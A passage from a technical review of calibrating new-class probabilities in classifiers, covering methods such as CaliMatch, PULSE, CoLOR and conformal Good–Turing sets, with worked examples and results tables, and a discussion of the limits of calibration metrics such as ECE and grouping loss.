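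CaliMatch is more relevant to u(x), because it calibrates a detector that outputs a new-class probability. Bae, Kim and Do, in *CaliMatch*, designed it for training on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, some of which belong to new classes. It combines an ordinary classifier, with probabilities pₖ, and K separate detectors, each of which gives a probability qₖ that the input belongs to class k rather than to anything else. The new-class probability is

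1 − Σₖ pₖ · qₖ

If the classifier gives 0.881 for cat and 0.119 for dog, and their detectors give 0.6 and 0.1, the unknown output is 1 − (0.881 × 0.6) − (0.119 × 0.1) = 0.46.

To calibrate both parts, CaliMatch groups validation predictions by confidence and measures the accuracy in each group. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the training label for the true class becomes 0.8 instead of 1 for examples with that confidence. It also learns one temperature for the classifier and another for the detectors. The next table compares CaliMatch with OpenMatch, a similar method without calibration, when 60% of the unlabelled images belonged to new classes. ECE and F1 are for the decision between known and new classes.

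| Data | ECE, OpenMatch | ECE, CaliMatch | F1, OpenMatch | F1, CaliMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.126 | 0.064 | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.338 | 0.114 | 0.696 | 0.687 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.396 | 0.238 | 0.688 | 0.691 |

On ImageNet, ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.070. These figures are better evidence than a low ECE on known classes, because they measure the detector's calibration on data that included new classes. They also show that calibration can improve a great deal while detection stays about the same.

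But Bae and colleagues fit the calibration to labelled images from known classes only, so the method doesn't guarantee calibration on new classes. An ECE of 0.238 on TinyImageNet is still very high. Calibration also depends on the share of inputs that come from new classes. Suppose a detector output of 0.5 is exactly right when 60% of inputs are new. If the same kinds of inputs arrive but only 10% are new, the correct probability is about 0.07.

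### When an unknown output is calibrated

For the extra-class method, v(x) has the same form as u(x), with π in place of ε and o(x) in place of q(x | new). The ideal unknown output therefore equals u(x) if the outliers are distributed like the new classes, the known inputs are distributed as in the source data, and outliers make up the same share of the training weight as new classes do of the target data. A real network must also come close enough to the ideal output, and this is no more certain than it is for an ordinary classifier.

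If ε is known, a wrong proportion is easy to correct with the Bayes correction for label shift, treating unknown as one of the classes. The correction multiplies the probability of unknown by a weight of ε/π and the probability of each known class by (1 − ε)/(1 − π), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a network trained with equal weight on known examples and outliers gives a photograph 0.088 for cat, 0.012 for dog and 0.9 for unknown. If new classes make up 10% of the target data, the weights are 1.8 for the known classes and 0.2 for unknown, and the corrected probabilities are 0.44, 0.06 and 0.5. If the proportions among the known classes also change, each known class needs its own weight.

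Correcting the proportion doesn't help if the outliers don't resemble the new classes. Suppose ε is 10% and the developer has set π to match. If a kind of photograph is a tenth as common among the outliers as among the known animals, the unknown output for it is 0.011. But if it is nine times as common among the new animals that actually arrive as among the known ones, the correct output is 0.5. Weighting each outlier by q(x | new) / o(x) would fix this in principle, but the developer would need to know what the new classes look like and have outliers that cover everything in them.

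Post-hoc calibration can correct a badly constructed unknown output, but only if the calibration set is a labelled random sample of target data, with the new classes present in their natural proportion. Conventional calibration methods instead assume that every input belongs to a known class, as *MetaMax* (2022) points out. If 10% of the photographs with an OpenMax unknown output near 0.42 show new animals, the calibration map should change 0.42 to 0.10. That 0.10 is calibrated for the target data the sample came from, but it may be wrong when a different new class arrives or the same one becomes more common.

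## Estimating how much of the data belongs to new classes

Source data alone can't supply the new-class probability u(x), but two other kinds of evidence can at least help estimate how common new classes are. A large sample of unlabelled target data may contain inputs that the known classes can't account for. If many labels in a labelled sample occur only once, there are probably other labels that the sample doesn't include. Each kind of evidence requires an assumption, and the two assumptions fail in different circumstances.

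### A bound from unlabelled data

Suppose 30% of known-class inputs get scores in a certain range, but only 24% of target inputs do. If new classes make up a share ε of the target data, then known-class inputs with scores in that range make up (1 − ε) × 0.30 of it. This can't be more than 0.24, so 1 − ε is at most 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, and ε is at least 20%.

If no new-class input falls in the range, ε is exactly 20%. If 6% of new-class inputs do, ε is 25%, because 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.24. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) gives the general relation, which in the notation used here is

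(target share in range) / (known-class share in range) = (1 − ε) + ε · (new-class share in range) / (known-class share in range)

The last term is never negative, so every range gives a valid bound, and the range with the smallest ratio gives the tightest one.

The 30% must describe the known-class inputs in the target data, so the developer has to adjust it for label shift. If the range holds 50% of cats and 10% of dogs, it holds 30% of a source dataset with equal numbers of each. At a shelter where 20% of the animals are cats and 80% are dogs, it holds 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Without the adjustment, the ratio would be 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60, and the developer would conclude that at least 40% of the animals belong to new classes, when none do.

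When there is only one known class, estimating how much of the data belongs to new classes is a positive-unlabelled learning problem. The learner has a labelled sample from one class, the positives, and an unlabelled sample that mixes positives with everything else. Photographs have too many dimensions for a direct comparison of the two samples. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) therefore reduces the problem to one dimension by training a classifier on the two samples and using its output probabilities.

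Best Bin Estimation, which Garg, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), applies the bound to such scores. It considers all ranges of the form "scores above a threshold", where high scores indicate the known class. Simply choosing the smallest ratio would be risky, because a range with few examples can have a small ratio by chance. The method therefore adds a penalty for sampling error to each ratio and chooses the threshold with the smallest total:

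ratio + (1 + γ) / (known-class share above threshold) · [√(log(4/δ) / 2m) + √(log(4/δ) / 2n)]

Here m and n are the numbers of target and known-class examples, and δ and γ are constants, usually 0.1 and 0.01. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the penalty is about 0.027 divided by the range's share of known-class inputs. The range with 30% of known-class inputs and a ratio of 0.80 has a total of 0.89. A range with 1% of known-class inputs and a ratio of 0.60 has a total of 3.3, so the method does not select it. The estimate of 1 − ε is the ratio at the chosen threshold, without the penalty.

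### When the data determine the share

Without further assumptions, the data can provide only a lower bound on ε. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. No amount of unlabelled photographs could distinguish a shelter with 80% cats and dogs and 20% foxes from one with 60% cats and dogs and 40% new animals, half of them foxes and half animals that look exactly like the cats and dogs.

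Garg and colleagues examine which assumptions do rule it out when a new class arrives and the known classes undergo label shift, a setting they call open-set label shift. They prove that, when every class occurs in the target data, the shares can only be determined if some set of inputs satisfies two conditions: the new class never produces these inputs, and the known classes produce them in patterns that are different enough to tell apart. (Formally, the matrix of probabilities p(x | y) for these inputs has full column rank.)

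Such a set helps only if the developer knows which set it is, and they may not. This example, adapted from Garg and colleagues, has two known classes, cats and dogs, and five possible inputs. The developer knows the percentages in the first three columns. The last two columns show two different new classes, each consistent with those percentages.

| Input | Cats | Dogs | Target data | New class if ε = 40% | New class if ε = 31% |
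|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 6.75% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.65% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0% | 0.96% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 76.25% | 98.39% |

The target data could be 30% cats, 30% dogs and 40% new animals, or 19% cats, 50% dogs and 31% new animals. In the first case the new class never produces inputs 3 and 4, and in the second it never produces inputs 1 and 2. The choice also affects individual predictions. For input 1, u(x) is 0.4 × 0.17 / 0.356 = 0.19 in the first case and 0 in the second. (The original gives 6.45% for the new class at input 3 in the last column, but the numbers only add up with 0.645%.)

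Either of two stronger conditions is sufficient:

- **Strong positivity:** each known class produces some inputs that no other class produces, whether known or new. The share of a class is then the smallest value of q(x) / p(x | class) over all the inputs it can produce, which is the score-range bound applied to single inputs.
- **Separability:** the new class never produces an input that a known class can produce, and the known classes differ enough from one another to tell apart.

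These conditions are not always necessary, and Garg and colleagues leave the gap between necessary and sufficient conditions open. In practice, nobody can check either condition from unlabelled data, because both concern what the new class looks like.

### PULSE step by step

Under strong positivity, one simple way to estimate ε is to treat each known class in turn as the positive class and all others as negative, estimate its share of the target data, and subtract the sum of these shares from 1. But positive-unlabelled methods tend to overestimate the positive share, and these errors add up across classes. If the estimates for ten known classes are each one percentage point too high, the estimate of ε is ten points too low.

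Garg and colleagues therefore designed PULSE to use these separate estimates only for the relative proportions of the known classes:

1. Split the source and target data into training and held-out parts, and train an ordinary classifier on the labelled source data.
2. For each known class, apply Best Bin Estimation to the classifier's output for that class, comparing held-out source examples of the class with held-out target inputs. Rescale the estimated shares to add up to 1.
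3. Resample the source data in these proportions, so that it resembles the known part of the target data.
4. Train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the resampled source data from the target data. After a few rounds, use its scores and Best Bin Estimation to estimate ε.
5. Discard the share 1 − ε of target training inputs that look most like known ones, and continue training the discriminator with the remainder as examples of the new class. Re-estimate ε after each round.
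6. Multiply the discriminator's output by the classifier's corrected probabilities for the known classes, and assign what is left to the new class.

The fifth step is included because a large network can memorise which photographs came from the target data and then classify even the cats and dogs among them as new. Discarding the inputs that look most familiar removes most of the reduction in training loss that memorising would give.

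Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text, skin diseases, tumours and cell types. They chose some classes at random to serve as a single new class, which made up 22% to 64% of the target data, and split the others at random between source and target. The table compares PULSE with the simple method of separate estimates and with the best earlier method for open-set domain adaptation in their main results. Errors in ε are in percentage points.

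| Data | Accuracy, earlier method | Accuracy, separate estimates | Accuracy, PULSE | Error in ε, separate estimates | Error in ε, PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 36.3% | 63.4% | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 (objects) | 42.2% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Newsgroups-20 (text) | 43.4% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 37.3 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris (cells) | 76.5% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 30.7 | 5.8 |
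| BreakHis (tumours) | 71.5% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet (skin) | 43.8% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 31.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE was between 5 and 19 points more accurate than the earlier methods. Part of this gain may come from the thresholds for rejecting an input. The earlier methods used their default thresholds, and Garg and colleagues found that changing them improved the results. PULSE's estimates of ε were also better than the separate estimates on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, however, a plain discriminator between source and target data had an error of 4.6 points, compared with 7.8 for PULSE.

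These tests favour PULSE because the random split guarantees that known classes look the same in both datasets. The method also depends on each class having a "pure top bin", a range of high scores that contains almost no inputs from other classes. Garg and colleagues prove that, given such ranges, the estimated shares converge to the true ones as the source and target data grow, though the error bound grows with the number of classes. They found nearly pure ranges in their datasets. If a new class gets high scores for a known one, as with the dogs that a network confidently labelled as trucks, there may be no such range, and the estimate of ε will be too low.

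### A model that allows overlap

The semiparametric method of Liu and colleagues doesn't require any range of inputs to be free of new classes. It assumes instead that the distributions of all the classes, including the new one, are related by a formula:

q(x | class k) = q(x | class 0) · exp(αₖ + βₖ · φ(x))

Class 0 is any one of the known classes, and its distribution can have any shape. The developer chooses the features φ(x), such as the measurements themselves or the output of a pretrained network. The data determine the numbers αₖ and βₖ.

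Two bell curves with the same width satisfy this formula. For the earlier pair, centred at 0 (known) and 2 (new), the ratio of the new density to the known one is exp(2x − 2). The curves overlap everywhere, so neither strong positivity nor separability holds. The formula still identifies ε, because a mixture of the new class and lookalikes of the known class would generally not fit it.

Liu and colleagues fit the model by extending the EM procedure for estimating shares of known classes to include the new class. Each round also refits αₖ and βₖ with a weighted logistic regression. Unlike the original procedure, this one can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood that isn't the global one, so they recommend running it from several starting points. The method also gives a confidence interval for each share, which PULSE does not.

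In a simulation with three known classes and a new class that made up 40% of the target data, Liu and colleagues' estimates of ε were typically off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 10 for PULSE. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true shares in 93% to 95% of runs. However, Liu and colleagues generated the data from overlapping bell curves, which fit their model and violate PULSE's assumptions.

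They also tested both methods on 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the new class. Each known class made up 20% of the target data, and the new class made up 40%.

| Class | True share | Semiparametric estimate | 95% interval | PULSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5% to 23.0% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6% to 21.0% | 13.3% |
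| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0% to 21.4% | 36.8% |
| Most expensive (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7% to 44.2% | 38.8% |

PULSE was slightly closer on the share of the new class, but it badly misjudged the shares of the known ones, and its accuracy was 78.9% compared with 94.5%. This problem is much easier than classifying photographs because each phone has only 20 features. If the formula is wrong, the intervals can be narrow and still miss the true shares. Liu and colleagues leave both large numbers of features and errors in the formula to future work.

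### When the known classes also look different

Both methods assume that the known classes still look the same, so input shift can make their estimates wrong. If ordinary cats become rarer and hairless cats more common, a score range that held 30% of known-class inputs might hold only 24%, and the bound would imply that at least 20% of the animals belong to new classes.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption. They allow any change in the known classes as long as every kind of known input in the target data could also have occurred in the source data. But they require separability, which means that some classifier in the family under consideration can distinguish new inputs from known ones without error. They prove that strong positivity is no longer enough, because for any method there are cases that satisfy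 strong positivity and have a perfect classifier, but where the method does no better than chance.

Under these assumptions, hairless cats may become more common, but at least a few of them can appear in the source data, whereas foxes cannot. What matters is whether the source data contain inputs of a given kind at all, and not how the proportions change. Their method, CoLOR, looks for the largest group of target inputs with almost no counterpart in the source data:

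1. Choose several candidate values for the new-class share.
2. Train one network with an ordinary classifier on top and a separate detector for each candidate value. Each detector should flag at least its candidate share of the target inputs and as few source inputs as possible.
3. On held-out data, discard every detector that flags 1% or more of the source inputs. Of the remaining ones, keep the detector that flags the most target inputs.

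If three detectors flag 5%, 10% and 15% of the target inputs, and 0.1%, 0.4% and 3% of the source inputs, a 1% tolerance for flagged source inputs rules out the third. The method keeps the second because it flags more target inputs than the first, which suggests an ε of about 10%. The tolerance makes the method practical but allows errors. For example, if hairless cats make up 0.5% of the source data and 10% of the target data, a detector that flags all of them as new still passes the test.

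Chaudhari and colleagues' finite-sample theorem for CoLOR is much narrower than their description of the method as guaranteed to work. It covers a simplified version of the rule with a linear model, a single known class, bell-shaped data and more parameters than training examples, but not the deep networks in their experiments. When the new class is rare and several other conditions hold, the simplified rule has an AUROC above 0.9 with high probability, while an ordinary discriminator between source and target data has one below 0.5.

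In those experiments, they changed the mix of subtypes within each known class or, for product reviews, the mix of positive and negative opinions. The new classes made up about 7% to 16% of the target data on average, considerably less than in the tests of PULSE. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the new classes.

| Data | Source-target discriminator | PULSE | CoLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
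| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

CoLOR had the highest AUROC in 14 of 15 trials on the scenes. Its advantage was less clear on CIFAR-100, where a method that uses no target data reached 0.76, almost the same as CoLOR, and PULSE had a slightly better combined score for detecting new classes and recognising known ones. On the scenes, PULSE did worse than the plain discriminator even when the known classes hadn't changed (0.82 versus 1.00), so the change in known classes doesn't fully explain its poor results. The rarity of the new classes may be one reason, since Chaudhari and colleagues found that existing methods got much worse as ε decreased.

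### From a share to a probability for each input

Once ε is known, u(x) follows from the ratio of two densities:

1 − u(x) = (1 − ε) · q(x | known) / q(x)

A discriminator can estimate this ratio in the same way as the weights for input shift. It is trained to distinguish target inputs from known-class examples (adjusted for label shift), using equal numbers of each. If d is its predicted probability that x came from the known-class examples rather than the target inputs, the estimated ratio is d / (1 − d).

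With ε = 20%, a photograph with d = 0.5 has u(x) = 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20. At d = 0.4, u(x) is 0.47, and at d = 0.2 it is 0.80. Above d = 0.556, the formula gives a negative u(x), so either ε or d must be wrong. An error in ε affects most photographs. If the developer estimates ε as 10% instead of 20%, u(x) at d = 0.5 falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

PULSE instead uses its discriminator's output directly as 1 − u(x). This is reasonable when new and known inputs don't overlap, because the output should then be near 0 or 1. When they do overlap, the output may be wrong for two reasons. First, the procedure discards the most familiar-looking target inputs and labels all the rest as new, so it may label either every copy of an ambiguous photograph as new or none of them. Second, it gives the known and new examples equal total weight, whatever the value of ε. If a kind of photograph is equally common in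 both groups, the ideal output is then 0.5, although 1 − u(x) is 0.8 when ε is 20%. The Bayes correction for label shift would fix this second problem. Elsewhere in the same paper, Garg and colleagues also give a loss function whose weights match the two groups' shares of the target data.

The semiparametric method has the best theoretical support here. Liu and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the probability of every class, including the new one, and prove that its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of source and target examples. The probabilities therefore approach calibration as N grows, provided the assumed relation between the classes is correct. CoLOR doesn't estimate u(x). Its detectors produce scores for separating known from new inputs, but their training doesn't tie those scores to frequencies.

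None of the three papers measures the calibration of the new-class probability in its main results. All three report accuracy. Garg and colleagues also report the error in ε, Liu and colleagues report the quality of the estimated shares, and Chaudhari and colleagues report how well the scores separate new inputs from known ones. Even a perfect estimate of ε would not show that the new-class probabilities are calibrated, since a method could get the average of u(x) right and still assign the wrong values to individual photographs.

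### Why ordinary conformal sets miss unseen labels

The second kind of evidence comes from counting labels, and its main use so far is in conformal prediction. Instead of a probability for each label, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. A common version works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on part of the labelled data.
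2. For each example in a separate calibration set, compute how unusual its true label looks to the classifier, for instance as 1 minus the probability of that label.
3. For a new input, compute the same score for every possible label. The p-value of a label is the number of calibration scores that are at least as high, plus 1, divided by the size of the calibration set plus 1.
4. Output all labels whose p-value is above α, where 1 − α is the chosen rate.

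With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, a label is in the set if 10 or more of the calibration scores are at least as high as its own. If the tenth-highest calibration score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph with 0.881 for cat and 0.119 for dog gets the set {cat}, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 gets {cat, dog}.

The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the labelled examples and the new one are equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, though a poor one will produce large sets. The guaranteed coverage is an average over the population, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of input than for others.

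A prediction set can't include a label that never occurs in the labelled data, so its coverage can't exceed the probability that the next label has already been seen. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model where the label after n examples is new with probability θ / (θ + n), and θ controls how often new labels appear. With θ = 100 and n = 100, the next label has a 50% chance of being new, so sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time contain it at most 50% of the time.

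### The Good–Turing estimate

In practice, the chance of an unseen label is unknown, but the number of labels that occur exactly once provides an estimate. In a wildlife survey with 1,000 labelled photographs, suppose that 40 species appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next photograph shows an unseen species is

(labels seen once) / (examples) = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

We can see why this works by removing each photograph in turn and checking whether its species appears in the other 999. The species is missing for exactly 40 photographs, or 4%. If the data are exchangeable, the next photograph therefore has about a 4% chance of showing a new species. This estimate doesn't depend on what the unseen species look like.

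The 4% is an estimate for the whole survey. To apply it to individual photographs, Xie and colleagues turn it into a p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new. One version ignores the photograph's content and gives a p-value of (40 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 0.041. A more informative version scores every photograph by how closely it resembles the species that occur at least twice. Of the 40 photographs whose species occurs only once, it then counts only those that score at least as high as the new photograph. If 10 of them do, the p-value is 11 / 1,001 = 0.011. If none does, it is 0.001.

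A low p-value is evidence that the label is not new. The p-value is not an estimate of u(x), because it can't exceed 0.041 in this survey, even for a photograph that almost certainly shows an unseen species.

### Conformal sets with a place for unseen labels

Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the possible labels, which stands for every label not yet seen. Their method, conformal Good–Turing classification, combines ordinary conformal prediction with two tests. The first uses the p-value just described and leaves the joker out if there is enough evidence that the label is not new. The second tests the hypothesis that the label has occurred before, and outputs the joker alone if there is enough evidence against that hypothesis. When the tests are inconclusive, the prediction set contains both the joker and the labels from ordinary conformal prediction.

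The developer divides the permitted error rate α among the three parts. The final set misses the true label only if ordinary conformal prediction omits it when it is a seen label, the first test wrongly removes the joker, or the second wrongly removes the seen labels. The probabilities of these errors add up to at most α, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, counting the joker as correct for any unseen label.

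This guarantee can hold even when the method gets every photograph of an unseen species wrong. In the wildlife survey, a developer could permit an error rate of 10% and give 5% to ordinary conformal prediction, 5% to the first test and nothing to the second. The p-value for a new label is never above 0.041, so no set includes the joker. Every photograph of an unseen species then gets a wrong answer, but such photographs are rare enough to keep the overall error rate within 10%.

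In a simulation with 2,000 labelled examples and a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal sets fell further below the target as new labels became more common, while the new method stayed at or above it. Xie and colleagues also tested face recognition on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80%. The new method always reached the target with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs. Ordinary sets fell short when there were few labelled photographs and so many of the people were new.

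Xie and colleagues also made the prediction sets smaller by changing how they split the data. A random split may put the only photograph of a person in the calibration set, where the classifier can't learn from it. They always use such photographs for training instead, and reweight the calibration examples to preserve the guarantee.

In their experiments, the researchers used cross-validation on the same data to choose how to divide the permitted error rate among the three errors. The proof doesn't cover this, but coverage still held. The method also tends to include more labels than necessary, because adding up the chances of the three errors gives only an upper limit on the overall chance of error.

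### Rare classes and classes that arise later

Good–Turing estimation applies to rare classes in a single stable population. The unseen species in the survey were already present but happened not to appear in the first 1,000 photographs. A class that arises after data collection violates exchangeability, because its examples can only come at the end of the sequence. Xie and colleagues leave extensions to changing populations for future work.

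The number of diagnoses that occur only once in a hospital's records from before 2019 indicates how likely the next patient is to have a rare disease that isn't in the records, but it contains no information about the arrival of COVID-19. In an animal shelter's 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, no label occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0 and the p-value for a new label is 0.001. If rabbits later make up 10% of the shelter's animals, the method will normally leave the joker, which stands for any new label, out of its prediction sets and miss all the rabbits.

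Unlabelled photographs from the shelter could show what share of the animals are rabbits, if the cats and dogs still look the same and some range of scores contains few or no rabbits. In the wildlife survey, unlabelled photographs would be of little use for a rare species that looks almost exactly like a common one. The Good–Turing estimate includes that species, as long as the people labelling the photographs can tell the two apart.

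## What calibration metrics can and cannot show when new classes appear

A developer who estimates the new-class probability u(x) still needs to check whether the estimate matches observed frequencies. Most papers on calibration report the expected calibration error (ECE), usually on test data from the known classes. A low ECE on such data is weaker evidence of calibration on the known classes than it seems, and it is no evidence of calibration on new ones. If the test data include new classes, ECE depends on how many the researchers chose to include.

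### A perfect score without any information

Pavlovic gives a simple example of a useless classifier with zero ECE. A test set has seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and the classifier always predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7. It is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0, even though its prediction doesn't depend on the image.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score and log loss reward a classifier for giving higher confidence to inputs it is more likely to get right. Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of photographs correctly. The first always has confidence 0.9. The second has confidence 1 on 80% of the photographs, all of which it gets right, and confidence 0.5 on the rest, of which it gets half right. Both have zero ECE, but the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.09 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Afrin and Shihab made the Brier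 score and log loss their main measures for this reason. They treated ECE as secondary, partly because each of their test sets had only 24 answers, which they sorted into four bins.

Proper scores can't replace a calibration measure. A classifier that is always right with confidence 0.9 has a squared error of only 0.01, yet its ECE is 0.1. A proper score also doesn't show how much a classifier could improve. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that a Brier score of 0.15 could be the best that any classifier can achieve on noisy data, or a poor result on data where near-certainty is possible.

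### Errors from bins and small samples

The choice of bins can change ECE a great deal. For Pavlovic's nine images of cats, dogs and toads, ECE is 0.104 with five bins. With ten bins, one image's confidence of 0.70 falls on the boundary between two bins, and ECE is 0.176 if that image goes in the lower bin and 0.236 if it goes in the upper one.

Wide bins make ECE too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.78 and are right 68% of the time. The bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.70, so it adds nothing to ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.10.

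Small samples make ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 test predictions with confidence 0.8, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average, by chance. With 10,000 predictions at that confidence, the average difference is about 0.003. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences add up across bins instead of cancelling.

With a fixed number of bins, some error in ECE can remain however large the test set is. To remove it, the bins must become narrower as the test set grows, but not too quickly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, the bias from sampling becomes negligible when the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of examples. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) states that ordinary ECE converges to the true calibration error if each bin first fills up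 with data and the bins then shrink, assuming that the true frequency changes smoothly with the output.

### Estimating calibration error on held-out data

ECE is too high in small samples because it uses the same examples to decide whether a bin is overconfident and to measure by how much. Any chance difference then counts as an error. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, separate the two steps. With two classes, their method works as follows:

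1. Split the test data into five parts, and fit a recalibration map on four of them.
2. For each example in the remaining part, use the map only to decide whether the original probability f is too high or too low.
3. With y equal to 1 or 0 for the true label, record f − y if the map puts f too high and y − f if it puts f too low.
4. Repeat this for every part and average the results.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 held-out photographs a 0.8 probability of showing a cat, and 70 of them do. If the map correctly adjusts 0.8 downward, the estimate is 0.10, which is the true error. If it wrongly adjusts 0.8 upward, the estimate is −0.10. When the probabilities are already calibrated, the expected estimate is 0 whichever way the map adjusts them. On average, a poor map can therefore only lower the estimate, so the method gives a lower bound on the true error. It can also report overconfidence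 and underconfidence separately.

Testing an estimator of calibration error requires data whose true error is known. Berta and colleagues took the outputs of real classifiers on tabular data, fitted a separate model that assigned a "true" probability to each output, and drew new labels from those probabilities. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators they compared. The only earlier method among the five overestimated the error in 99% of trials, while V-ECE did so in 5% to 10%. But V-ECE's estimates were typically only about 70% of the true error when measured by ordinary distance, and 30% when measured by squared distance.

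For two classes, the case for replacing ECE is weaker. ECE with equal numbers of examples in each bin estimated the absolute error about as accurately as the default version of V-ECE, and estimators that reuse the test data ranked classifiers by that error better. Many of these two-class classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the comparison shows little about how the estimators handle larger errors.

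### Inputs with the same score but different probabilities

Even if calibration error were measured exactly, it would miss mistakes that cancel out among inputs with the same output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of patients to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% probability of cancer. Half of them might belong to a group in which everyone has cancer, and half to a group in which only 20% do. The 60% estimate would then be off by 40 percentage points from the cancer rate in each patient's group.

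The grouping loss measures this variation. Let s be the classifier's output, c the actual frequency among inputs with that output, and p the true probability for a particular input. For squared error, the expected score has three parts:

average of (s − c)² + average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

These are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. In the cancer example, they are 0, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to 0.24. The grouping and irreducible losses together make up the refinement loss. Ordinary recalibration doesn't reduce the grouping loss, because it still gives the same output to inputs that had the same output before.

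Since p is unknown, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take inputs with similar confidence, use half of them to find regions of the network's feature space where accuracy differs, and measure the accuracy in each region on the other half. They then correct for sampling noise and for the variation caused by grouping slightly different confidences in one bin.

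"Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks" measures grouping loss, the error from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. It tested 15 image classifiers and found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On paintings, toys and other renditions of the same classes, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, even after isotonic regression. A recalibrated ConvNeXt matched the overall frequencies but was strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. These images all showed known classes, but the same problem can occur with new ones. If new classes make up 10% of the target data, a classifier that gives every input a 0.1 probability of belonging to a new class is perfectly calibrated on that probability, yet it has the largest grouping loss that a calibrated output can have.

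Repeated labels measure this variation more directly. Suppose two annotators independently label photographs to which the classifier gives a cat probability of 0.6. If each photograph has a 60% chance of being labelled "cat", both annotators will choose that label for 36% of the photographs. If half the photographs always get that label and the others get it 20% of the time, both annotators will choose it for 52%. The difference, 0.16, is the grouping loss. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for models that predict numbers, building on earlier work by Johnson and colleagues on classification. It also shows why a single label per input is not enough. Counting one label twice gives 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24, which combines the grouping loss with the irreducible loss.

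### When annotators disagree

Most calibration sets have one label per input, often chosen by majority vote. If 60% of annotators call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, the majority label is "cat". A classifier that predicts the majority label for every such photograph counts as right every time, so the calibration map will raise its confidence towards 1. Single labels would not cause this problem if each came from one randomly chosen annotator instead of a vote, because the expected log loss would be the same as with the full distribution of answers.

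*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) measured the effect with two datasets that record many annotations per input. CIFAR-10H has about 51 annotations for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 for each pair of sentences, with annotators judging whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the distributions of annotators' labels, then compared the resulting probabilities with those distributions on held-out inputs.

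The temperature fitted to the distributions gave a better Brier score in all nine combinations of model and data. On CIFAR-10H the difference was only 0.002 to 0.003. The differences on ChaosNLI, which has one part from the SNLI dataset and another from MNLI, were much larger:

| Model and data | Brier, single labels | Brier, distributions | ECE, single labels | ECE, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
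| DistilBERT, SNLI part | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.130 |
| BERT-base, SNLI part | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| BERT-large, SNLI part | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.155 | 0.060 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI part | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.241 | 0.041 |
| BERT-base, MNLI part | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.204 | 0.054 |
| BERT-large, MNLI part | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.054 |

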